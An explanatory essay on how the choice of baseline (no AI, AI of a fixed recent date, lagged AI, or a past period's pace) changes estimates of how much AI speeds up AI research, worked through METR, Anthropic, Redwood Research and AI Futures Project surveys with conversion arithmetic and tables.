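# Choosing a Baseline for Measuring How Much AI Speeds Up AI Research: No AI, Recent AI or a Past Period

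## What a speedup figure compares, and how the baseline changes it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI models. The people who do it write software, run experiments on large clusters of chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. Since the early 2020s they have used AI for parts of the job, at first to complete lines of code and by 2026 to carry out whole programming tasks. Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up this work, because faster research could bring more capable AI sooner. Some AI companies have also tied precautions in their safety policies to the size of the speedup.

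The usual measure of that effect is a speedup, also called uplift. It is output or pace with present AI divided by output or pace in some other situation, called the baseline. A speedup of 1x means no difference from the baseline, and 2x means twice the output in the same time. A claim of "2x" is incomplete without a stated baseline. For example, in the same week on the same task, an engineer could work twice as fast as she would with no AI and 1.7 times as fast as she would with the AI of a year ago, so 2x and 1.7x would both be correct.

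Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, discusses three figures for the AI company Anthropic from spring 2026: 8x, 4x and "well short of" 2x. The figures measure different things and use different baselines, so a reader needs to know both the measure and the baseline before comparing them.

### Four baselines

Suppose an engineer writes a program in 10 hours with today's AI. She would need 20 hours with no AI and about 17 with AI from twelve months ago.

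The no-AI baseline is the same people doing their work now without any AI. Against it, the engineer's speedup is 20 divided by 10, or 2x. The recent-AI baseline lets the same people use AI, but only the systems that existed at a fixed, recent date, such as the end of 2022. A forecaster who uses this baseline in 2030 still compares the present with the AI of late 2022. The lagged-AI baseline lets people use the systems that existed a set interval earlier, such as twelve months, so its date moves forward over time. With a twelve-month lag, her speedup is 17 divided by 10, or 1.7x.

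All of these compare the present with a situation that nobody is in, so someone has to estimate how the engineer would have done in it. The historical-rate baseline is instead the pace of progress or output that people recorded in a past period, such as 2018 to 2024, with the staff, chips and software they had then. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute on questions for a panel of forecasters, used this kind of baseline to define a "3X acceleration of progress". The definition uses the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of training compute that older algorithms would need to get the same result. At 3x, the field makes as much progress in four months as it made in a year at the old pace.

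### Coding, research and overall progress

"Speedup" can refer to three quantities. Coding uplift is the speedup in writing software alone. Researcher uplift is the speedup in one researcher's total useful output, including both coding and non-coding work. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up overall AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

Researcher uplift can be serial or parallel, so an estimate is ambiguous unless it is labeled as one or the other. Kwa estimates what he calls serial uplift, where 2x means AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. Parallel uplift of 2x would mean AI is as useful as having twice as many researchers, which is usually worth less because people working side by side have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

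A gain in coding reaches overall progress much reduced, and Kwa's note gives a simple way to see by how much. He treats research output as a product of two inputs, code and everything else, each raised to a power:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. If AI then doubles the quantity of code and leaves the other work alone, research output rises by 2^0.5, or 1.4x. To convert this into the pace of R&D, Kwa uses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace could be roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who work 1.4 times as fast raise the pace of R&D by about 1.2x. The same gain can therefore be reported as 2x, 1.4x or 1.2x against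 the same baseline. By the same formula, doubling the pace of R&D without more compute takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, which would require about twelve times as much code if the uplift came only from coding.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) found the same pattern in *Takeoff Forecast* by thinking through a working month at an AI company. They guessed that AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast would speed up algorithmic progress only about 5x, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and settle on the next experiment. The exponents in Kwa's note give about 3.5x for the same 100x. Nobody has measured such a system, so both estimates rest on judgment, but in both, most of the coding speedup does not carry over to algorithmic progress.

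The loss has no fixed size, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the common argument that if a task takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. An estimate based on hours saved leaves out these gains.

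Their multiplier is also narrower than the one defined above. It covers only algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in how well a company turns computing power into capability, and it holds the growth of compute close to zero. As long as part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, a 5x speedup in algorithmic progress speeds up overall progress by less than 5x.

A speedup figure also depends on whether people are asked about the speed or the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. Every key question compared present work with work without access to AI. The median answer was 3x for speed, while the medians for three different questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive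 dashboard for her data in an hour, when doing it by hand would have taken days. But she would never have built it by hand, and her project hardly needs it.

Estimates from single tasks are higher still. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated time savings on the assisted tasks ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the real uplift, since people do not create ten times as much value whenever AI makes one task ten times as fast.

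### What "no AI" can mean

The no-AI baseline looks like the simplest of the four. In practice people use the phrase for three different situations.

One baseline is today's workers without their AI tools. METR used it when it asked survey respondents how many months they would have needed to produce last month's work if they "had not had access to AI". Respondents had to imagine their current job, with its current projects and code, without the tools. Losing the tools may slow people down more than gaining them sped people up. An engineer who has let AI write thousands of lines that she has never read will struggle to work on that code alone, and she may well be slower than she was before she started using AI. A speedup over this baseline therefore includes her dependence on the tools as well as their usefulness.

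Another baseline is a world that never had the tools, where teams would have hired differently and written their code by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a baseline like this. They assume that the human research staff kept growing at its historical rate, as if nothing had been automated, and that any hypothetical new hires have had time to settle in. They do this because, if they compared AI with a company's current staff, the multiplier would jump when the company dismissed engineers whom AI had made redundant, even though its AI had not changed. As they point out, their multiplier therefore does not apply to the people who actually work at the company.

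The last baseline is the actual years before AI tools. METR (2026) uses "your average workday in 2021, say" as its example of the tasks people did before AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on measuring AI's effect on productivity, proposes a fixed unit for AI capabilities, "2022-unassisted-engineer hours". A real year is useful because someone may have kept records of it. But much besides AI has changed since then, including the people on the team, the size of the code base and the problems still unsolved.

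The baseline can shift within a single document. Kokotajlo and Lifland first say that the leading company in their without-AI case is not allowed to use AI to speed up algorithmic progress. A few lines later they describe the same comparison as weeks of work with "no post-2024 AIs", which would let the company use every model released up to the end of 2024. That is a recent-AI baseline, and it gives a lower figure than a no-AI baseline would if the 2024 models were of any use.

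Choosing a baseline also means deciding what counts as AI. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, a set of interviews with AI researchers from the research organisation Forethought, notes in its introduction that code completion tools were already helping software engineers by 2022. An engineer at the end of 2022 may therefore have been using AI, so the proposed unit needs the word "unassisted" as well as the year. Web search raises the same difficulty, because search engines have long ranked pages with machine learning and many now show an AI-written answer above the results. A study that bans chatbots but allows search removes only part of the AI.

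A "no AI" baseline for AI research still has to include models, since they are what the researchers study. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the without-AI team experiment on models and use them in a "static role", for instance to generate synthetic training data, but not use AI to think up, rank or implement experiments. When estimators state their rules, readers can check whether two figures use the same one. Often, though, estimators leave the judgment to other people or to a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, instructed a language model to estimate how long a merged piece of code would have taken a person "WITHOUT any AI assistance", so the baseline is a model's estimate, not a measured time.

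### Converting one baseline into another

If two figures measure the same quantity, a reader can usually turn one into the other:

speedup over no AI = speedup over older AI × the older AI's own speedup over no AI

The engineer from the earlier example took 20 hours with no AI, 17 with the AI of a year ago and 10 with present AI. She was 20/17, or about 1.2, times as fast with the older AI as with no AI, and 17/10, or 1.7, times as fast with present AI as with the older AI. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the 17 and gives 20/10, or 2x, her speedup from present AI over no AI.

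METR's survey has real figures for the same calculation. Respondents put the value of their work with AI at a median of 1.3x for March 2025, looking back, and 2x for March 2026. Dividing gives about 1.5x for the AI of March 2026 against the AI of a year before. They also forecast 2.5x for March 2027, which is 1.25x against the AI of March 2026. So respondents expected AI to help them more each year, but with a smaller proportional gain each time, which is clear only after dividing. These ratios are approximate because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the individual ratios, and any errors in respondents' memories affect them too.

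Those errors can be serious. Kwa recalls METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. If work with the AI of that time took 20% longer, its speedup over no AI was about 0.83x. An engineer who now works at 2x over no AI would then work at 2.4x over the AI of early 2025, so the more recent baseline would give the larger number. The 2.4x figure applies only if she has to use the old tools. If she could choose, and knew that they slowed her down, she would work without them and the figure would fall back to 2x. A recent-AI or lagged-AI baseline should therefore state whether people have to use the older systems or can choose not to.

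The rule is exact only if the tasks and the measure stay the same along the chain, but AI changes which tasks people do. METR's note distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the tasks they used to do. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current tasks would have taken without AI. Uplift in value compares the worth of what they produce with and without AI. It lies between the other two as long as people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them.

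METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each. Her old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of her output is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it has risen by 41%.

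Now let a later AI halve the time for a pull request once more, to 15 minutes, so that she writes sixteen a day. This further step is plain arithmetic on METR's assumptions, and it shows what happens when someone chains two speedups that each use the task mix of their own period:

| Measure | Older AI over no AI | Present AI over older AI | Product of the two | Present AI over no AI, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
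| Time, old tasks | 1.33x | 1.33x | 1.78x | 1.60x |
| Value | 1.41x | 1.41x | 2.00x | 2.00x |
| Time, new tasks | 1.50x | 1.50x | 2.25x | 2.50x |

Converting with either time measure gives an error, in opposite directions for the two measures, because the engineer's work in the middle period differed from her work at either end. The value measure converts exactly. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, state that uplift in value is one well-defined ratio only if doing twice as much of every task produces exactly twice the value. Otherwise, the uplift depends on the level of output where you measure it. Statisticians who track the cost of living have long faced the same problem, since they must decide whether to price last year's shopping basket or this year's. Cunningham and Whitfill take their inequality from that literature.

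The gap widens as AI improves. In another METR example, AI makes pull requests five times as fast, and the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The extreme case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", which people do only because AI has made it quick. The time saved is then enormous and the added value small. Converting a figure based on time saved is likely to introduce this kind of error if AI made many new tasks worth attempting over the period measured.

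The historical-rate baseline does not fit the rule without an extra term, because it holds the people and the chips of a past period together with its AI:

present pace ÷ past pace = progress multiplier × (present pace without AI ÷ past pace)

The term in brackets need not equal 1. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which, with the exponents above, raises the total input to research by about 1.6x a year even without AI assistance. But research may also get harder as people use up the easier ideas. A doubling in the pace of progress could therefore come entirely from AI assistance or entirely from larger clusters. While AI gave researchers little help, forecasters could leave out the progress multiplier, in effect setting it to 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, long treated the present pace of progress in its model as equal to a "human-only" pace. It dropped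 that approximation in 2026 because it estimated that the speedup from AI had become too large to neglect.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Over time, a baseline fixed at one point, whether no AI or the AI of a named date, gives very different speedup figures from one that moves. A stylised path for coding uplift shows how large the difference can become. It assumes two median estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo from the AI Futures Project's 2026 update: coding uplift over no AI is 2x today, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The rest is calculated from those assumptions, and the later rows extend the trend well past the point where anyone should trust it.

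| Time | Over no AI | Over the AI of one year before today (fixed date) | Over the AI of twelve months earlier (moving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| In 12 months | 6.3x | 5.3x | 3.1x |
| In about 21 months | 20x | 17x | 4.3x |
| In 36 months | 148x | 124x | 5.1x |

On these assumptions, the excess a year ago was 0.19, so AI made coding about 1.2 times as fast. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives today's 1.7x. The fixed-date column always stays 16% below the no-AI column, so counting early code completion as AI or not changes the figures by a small, constant proportion. The moving column falls further behind the no-AI column as the speedup grows. When the no-AI figure reaches 20x, the twelve-month-lag figure is only about 4.3x. A 20x speedup is Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than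 stop using AI for coding.

It can never pass about 5.3x. Twelve months hold 2.4 doublings of five months each, and 2^2.4 is 5.3, so the excess a year ago was always the present excess divided by 5.3. If E is the present excess over 1, then

speedup over the AI of twelve months earlier = (1 + E) ÷ (1 + E/5.3)

While E is small, the ones dominate and the ratio stays near 1x. As E grows, the ones matter less and the ratio rises towards 5.3x. This ceiling depends only on the doubling time, not on the initial speedup over no AI. It would be about 10.8x with a doubling every three and a half months and about 3.3x with one every seven months.

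The choice of baseline therefore affects when a threshold takes effect, and whether it ever does. On the stylised path, a limit of 5x over no AI takes effect after ten months. The same limit against a twelve-month lag takes effect after 31 months, when coding runs at about 77x over no AI, and a limit of 6x against that lag never takes effect. Converting a lagged speedup into a speedup over no AI is also error-prone near the lagged figure's ceiling. A lagged speedup of 4.3x corresponds to about 19x over no AI, and one of 4.6x to about 29x, so a small error in the survey or experiment behind the lagged figure becomes a very large one in the converted figure.

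A lagged baseline measures how fast AI's usefulness is improving, much like an inflation rate, while a fixed baseline measures the effect accumulated since the starting point, much like a price level. Multiplying the lagged figures for successive years gives the fixed figure. On the stylised path, the starting 1.2x, multiplied by 1.7x for the year to today and 3.1x for the year after, gives the table's 6.3x over no AI. If AI stopped improving on the day it reached 20x, the twelve-month-lag figure would be 1x a year later, even though engineers using the same tools would still be working 20 times as fast as they could without them.

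## Comparing with no AI at all

Most published estimates of uplift, including METR's 2026 survey and Anthropic's March 2026 poll of its research staff, compare present work with work without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists four possible meanings of "productivity uplift". Three of them are speedups, and all three compare a company using its AI with the same company using none. Readers who see "4x" with no stated baseline will probably assume this one, so writers who mean another need to say so.

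### The case for a fixed zero

A speedup of 1x over no AI always means that AI makes no difference, whereas 1x over last year's AI may only mean that AI has stopped improving. With a no-AI baseline, people also don't have to agree on which old models to include in the comparison. In Redwood Research's definition, the imagined company has "no AI assistance (or only 2020 AIs)". Allowing 2020 AIs barely changes the baseline, since they gave researchers very little help.

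A no-AI baseline also captures gains that a comparison between two models leaves out. In 2025 Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff to try Claude Opus 4.5 on their own work. According to the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, most of them would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, the program through which they used it. Anthropic concluded that the program contributed more to the uplift than the model did. Comparing Opus 4.5 with its predecessor inside Claude Code would therefore miss the larger part of the gain, which a comparison with no AI would include.

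Safety policy gives another reason to compare with no AI. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the acceleration that AI itself causes. A threshold on a company's overall pace would also count any gains from more staff, better tooling or more chips. Comparing the same people on the same chips, with and without AI, isolates AI's contribution.

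Readers can also compare estimates of the speedup over no AI from different dates, but only if similar people answered a similar question both times. Anthropic's surveys don't meet this condition.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and believed that it raised their productivity by 50%, a speedup of 1.5x. Anthropic described this as a 2–3x increase on the year before. That figure is the ratio of the two productivity boosts, not a speedup, so it implies a boost of roughly 17% to 25% a year earlier. In terms of speedup, that is a rise from about 1.2x to 1.5x. Staff also had to recall the earlier year from memory. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked them to estimate what share of their work had involved AI tools twelve months before, in bands 20 percentage points wide.

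The surveys in the system cards were much smaller and were mainly meant to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 participants, mostly from the 30 staff members who used Claude Code the most. The participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included some from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It also acknowledged that people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well.

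Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the much larger March 2026 poll, in which 130 employees from across the research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have "without access to any AI models". The comparison covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

| Model | Who answered | Baseline as Anthropic states it | Median | Mean |
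|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 people, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Not stated | 2x | 3.2x (ordinary mean) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 people in mixed roles | Not stated | 2x | 2.5x (ordinary mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people from research teams | No AI models | About 4x | About 4x (geometric mean) |

Anthropic gives the first two sets of results as percentages, and a boost of 100% is 2x. The cards do not include the productivity question, so it is unclear whether respondents compared the new model with no AI or with the previous model. No AI is the more plausible baseline, because an upgrade from one version of Claude to the next is unlikely to have doubled most people's output.

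The mean fell from 3.2x to 2.5x between the first two surveys, although the newer model was better. Anthropic calls the Opus 4.6 estimates more modest than those from earlier surveys of "superusers". The samples were also small enough for one answer to change the mean a lot. Leaving out the highest of the 16 answers for Opus 4.6, a boost of 700%, would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%, or from 2.5x to 2.2x. The median was 2x in both surveys. In the Opus 4.5 survey, the choice of statistic also affected a safety judgement. Anthropic had decided in advance that a median below 3x would help rule out that the model could do a junior researcher's job. The median was well under that limit, but the mean was over it.

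Anthropic reports the 4x for Mythos Preview as the median answer in the essay and as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" in the model's system card. In the card, Anthropic gives the figure relative to zero AI assistance and adds that the answers varied widely. METR attributes the card's figure to a 130-person Slack poll, so both descriptions appear to concern the same answers. For the method, the essay refers readers to the system card of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

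The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. It suits ratios because answers of 2x and 0.5x average out to 1x. The same figure can be both the median and the geometric mean. For example, answers of 1x, 4x and 16x have a median and geometric mean of 4x, because each answer is four times the one before. Their ordinary mean is 7x.

The difference matters when people compare dates. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Redwood's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* divided the 4x by the Opus 4.6 mean of 2.52x and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. Dividing the two is sound in principle, but 2.52x is an ordinary mean and 4x is a geometric mean. The medians, 2x and 4x, give a gain of 100%. Neither result separates the effect of a better model from the effect of asking 130 research staff instead of 16 people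 in mixed roles.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR has shown developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The answers should already have been low because the question covered only projects that people would have worked on regardless, which leaves out the extra work they took on because AI made it quick. That makes it similar to METR's uplift on old tasks, the lowest of its three measures. Yet the median was higher than the 3x that METR's respondents gave for speed. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the public did, and they may use it better. They may also have overlooked the limit on which projects to count. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, with AI, which would inflate their answers.

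Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. The 4x claim is very strong if it refers to serial uplift, and much weaker if it means that people would take four times as long to do their current tasks by hand. Both versions use the no-AI baseline. Redwood Research puts the serial uplift at about 1.55x, and at about 1.75x for research engineering alone. It has low confidence in these outside guesses, but it thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the matter in some detail would give estimates closer to 1.5x than to 4x. So estimates for one company at one time can differ by more than a factor of two even when they use the same baseline.

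Anthropic shared the questions from its Opus 4.6 survey with METR, which therefore saw more of the survey than the public did. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR noted that the survey's title referred to the safety level at stake and that its opening line told staff the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision about that level. Anthropic also contacted five people who had at first answered that the model could, or soon would, replace a junior researcher. METR thought this might lead staff to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because participants in its own trial had overstated it. These two errors would push the 16 people's productivity estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

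### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey covers a wider group. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so people with strong or unusual views about AI may be overrepresented. About 70% of respondents received payment, $200 on average. Half regularly used Claude Code. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for 7 months.

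Besides its question about speed, METR asked three about value, which it defined as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

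METR designed the months and fraction questions to give matching answers. Someone who would need two months to deliver one month's value would deliver half as much in one month, so 2x on the first question corresponds to one half on the second. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected larger numbers on the copies question, because it describes parallel uplift, but found no clear sign of them. People most likely relied on a general impression instead of working through each scenario.

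Respondents answered with reasonable care, however. Different value measures correlated moderately with each other, and METR discarded only 10 of the original 359 responses for poor quality. But METR points out that this kind of consistency shows only that people have a fairly stable belief about their uplift, and does little to test whether the belief is true.

METR illustrates the gap between speed and value with an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 156 hours (36 plus 120), or 3.9 times as long, but the academic is not 3.9 times as valuable to the university that week. METR expected many cases like this, so it was surprised that the median speed answer was not further above the value answers. The speed median is also the least stable of the main results,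 since it changes with how strictly METR filters out doubtful responses.

The speedup of about 1.5x over the AI of a year earlier, which comes from dividing METR's medians of 2x and 1.3x, is only a rough conversion. For three respondents with the following answers, it would be well off:

| Respondent | March 2025, over no AI | March 2026, over no AI | March 2026, over the AI of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
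| A | 1.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| B | 1.3x | 2.6x | 2.0x |
| C | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.0x |
| Median | 1.3x | 2.0x | 2.0x |

The medians over no AI are the same as METR's, and dividing the 2026 median by the 2025 median gives 1.5x. But two of the three people doubled their output over the year, so the median gain is 2x. The median person is B in 2025 and A in 2026, so the ratio of medians compares two different people. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid this by calculating each person's gain first and then taking the median.

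If everyone overstates their uplift by the same factor in both years, the factor cancels in the conversion and the 1.5x stands, even though the 1.3x and the 2x are both wrong. If people overstate one year more than the other, the error does not fully cancel. METR notes that the 1.3x estimate agrees with what developers in its early 2025 trial believed about their own speedup, but the times METR measured in that trial contradicted those beliefs. If people overstated only the earlier year, the true speedup over that year's AI is above 1.5x.

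### Imagining work without AI

The main objection to the no-AI baseline is that respondents have to imagine doing their current work in a way they have given up. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months, and it reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. People are also reluctant to try working without AI again. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour.

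The question was much easier to answer a year or so earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. In Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), about half of the technology workers used language models for two hours or less a week. Most still did a large part of an ordinary week's work without AI, and they expected only a modest drop in productivity if they lost the tools. Later estimates of the speedup over no AI therefore rest on weaker knowledge of the baseline than earlier ones.

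The average respondent to METR's survey had spent more than ten of those 12 years programming without AI, and probably remembers well how long familiar kinds of tasks used to take. That memory helps little with work that nobody would have attempted without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The work took no more than a month, so the speedup over no AI was at least 48x if the estimate is taken literally. But nobody would have spent four years on these fixes, so the 48x is a poor measure of what they were worth.

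METR has reasons to think the speedups people report in surveys may be too large. Developers overstated their speedup in its early 2025 trial, the only study it knows of that collected both estimates and measurements from the same people. Surveys have also generally found larger effects than field experiments. METR is cautious about that comparison because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better, so part of the gap could be real progress.

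METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other subgroup. They may know about the bias found in the earlier trial and correct for it, or they may correct too much. Their tasks may also differ from other people's, or leave them less room to switch to work where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, people who know about the bias give more accurate answers, and the medians for the whole sample are too high.

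METR also checked the seven respondents who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see what two of them had published and was confident that both had overstated the change. It suspected the same of two others, whose accounts did not fit what it knows of coding agents. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity or speed, not in value. It could not judge the other two. These seven cases are weak evidence about the middle of the distribution, but they make it risky to use an average that a few very high answers can pull up.

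The survey also asked how much salary respondents would give up to keep AI tools for a month, which doesn't require them to estimate their productivity. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR regards this as roughly in line with the reported gains but calls the evidence weak, because a language model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire wage. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the extra value goes to their employers. METR now recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead, since they are closer to the people who decide what AI tools are worth to a company. It would also like to repeat the salary question with real stakes, so that some respondents lose their AI tools for a month.

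## Comparing with the AI of a recent date

An estimator can ask people to imagine working with the AI of a few years ago instead of with no AI. The best-known speedup figures of this kind come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. A side panel on the website shows forecasts, for different points in the story, of the factor by which AI speeds up the leading company's algorithmic progress. The forecasts were 1.05x for December 2024, 1.13x for April 2025, 1.21x for August 2025 and 1.30x for December 2025, and the story reaches 1.5x in early 2026.

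In the scenario, algorithmic progress is about half of AI progress, so if compute keeps growing as before, the 1.5x speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress only about 1.25x as fast.

### A survey with five answers

The evidence behind the early figures was a small survey. From November 2024 to March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main question, which eight people answered, was how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best researcher. An optional question, apparently on the same form, asked "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" Respondents had to compare the present with having no AI from after 2022, so the baseline included every model up to the end of that year.

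Five people answered, most of them in November. They estimated the speedup for their whole company, not for themselves, at 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The team has reported the result both as a median of 1.15x from four researchers and as 1.2x. These figures are compatible, since the median is 1.2x for all five answers and 1.175x without the 2x, which someone summarising from memory could round either way. But it is unclear which four answers the 1.15x refers to. Leaving out the lowest answer instead, which came from someone who no longer worked at a frontier company, gives a median of 1.25x.

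The ordinary mean is even less stable, falling from about 1.35x to 1.18x when the 2x answer is removed. So the survey shows little more than that a few insiders believed AI was already helping somewhat.

### The argument over the baseline

In spring 2025 a reader of the scenario on the LessWrong forum argued that 1.13x was far too low and the true figure was probably around 2x. The reader mentioned a researcher who claimed to get two to ten times as much done as before, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said that engineering no longer held the company back. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, cited the survey in reply. He added that the multiplier describes a company's research progress, which also depends on compute and data, so it should be lower than the speedup in researchers' labour. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa uses for labour, a researcher uplift of 2x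 speeds up progress by about 1.5x. The reader's examples were therefore closer to the panel's figure than they looked, though still well above it.

The reader then offered an even-odds bet of $100 that a new survey would give at least 1.33x. Lifland saw no need to bet against that, since it sounded about right. But the panel did not reach even 1.30x until December 2025, so the reader concluded that the world was about seven months ahead of the forecast. Lifland realised the survey and the panel used different baselines. The survey allowed AI up to the end of 2022, while he believed the panel allowed AI up to the end of 2023. The reader was planning to run the survey again and offered to change its cutoff year to 2023, then did so once Lifland agreed.

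The reader asked why the baseline was not simply "no AI help", especially if the authors thought the older models were mostly useless. Lifland gave three reasons:

- A world without AI help is harder to compare with because it is longer ago.
- Something close to today is the easiest baseline to have in mind when thinking about future speedups.
- A more recent baseline is "a bit nicer" for modelling timelines and takeoff.

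The reader replied that people would underrate how much AI was speeding up progress, because most would take the panel's figures as speedups over no AI, as the reader had. The reader proposed a new label, "AI provides the following speedups from a baseline of 2022/3 AI". Lifland first told the reader to go ahead, which the reader took to mean that the survey form should ask about work without AI. Lifland then said that he had misunderstood. He thought the form should keep the 2023 cut-off, and he was unsure about changing the website. He said that a longer label would add complexity and that he doubted many people were confused in a way that mattered.

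Lifland also noticed that the timelines and takeoff models seemed to allow 2024 AI models in the baseline. The project therefore had three cut-off years, one each for the survey, the website and the forecasting models. The table converts the panel's figures to the other two cut-offs. The conversion uses the team's best guess, given alongside the survey median, that the speedup over 2022 AI was 1.1x in December 2024.

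| Month | Over the AI of end-2022 (survey) | Over the AI of end-2023 (panel) | Over the AI of end-2024 (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.10x | 1.05x | 1.00x |
| April 2025 | 1.18x | 1.13x | 1.08x |
| August 2025 | 1.27x | 1.21x | 1.15x |
| December 2025 | 1.36x | 1.30x | 1.24x |

If the baseline is the AI available at the models' cut-off date, the speedup for December 2024 must be 1x, however useful AI was, because no later AI existed yet. The panel's estimate of 1.05x cannot have used that baseline.

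### From 1.2x to 1.05x

The reader also asked how a survey result of 1.2x had become 1.05x on the website. Lifland was not sure but guessed that the team had estimated the panel's figures mostly independently and then checked them against the survey. He called the early numbers quick, rough best guesses. He still thought the two were roughly consistent, for three reasons. The survey used the earlier baseline year. Respondents had probably not allowed enough for progress speeding up less than researchers do. And the team gave weight to its own views because it had thought about the question for longer, although he granted that the respondents had the advantage of doing frontier research.

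He thought the 2023 models were not particularly useful and guessed that respondents' answers would hardly have changed if the form had named a different year. He was more concerned that respondents had confused labour with progress, and he judged from their other answers that at least two had not understood the difference.

A rough calculation shows how much each reason could explain. Suppose all the respondents really estimated the speedup in researchers' labour. Converting their 1.2x into a speedup in progress then depends on how strongly progress responds to labour. Kwa's exponent of 0.55 is one possibility. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion paper on when AI will automate coding, suggests that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15% once compute limits are taken into account, which implies an exponent of about 0.34. Any remaining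 gap to 1.05x has to come from the usefulness of 2023 AI compared with 2022 AI, or from the team's own judgement.

| Assumption about the 1.2x | As a speedup in progress | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents meant labour, exponent 0.34 | 1.06x | 1.01x |
| Respondents meant labour, exponent 0.55 | 1.11x | 1.05x |
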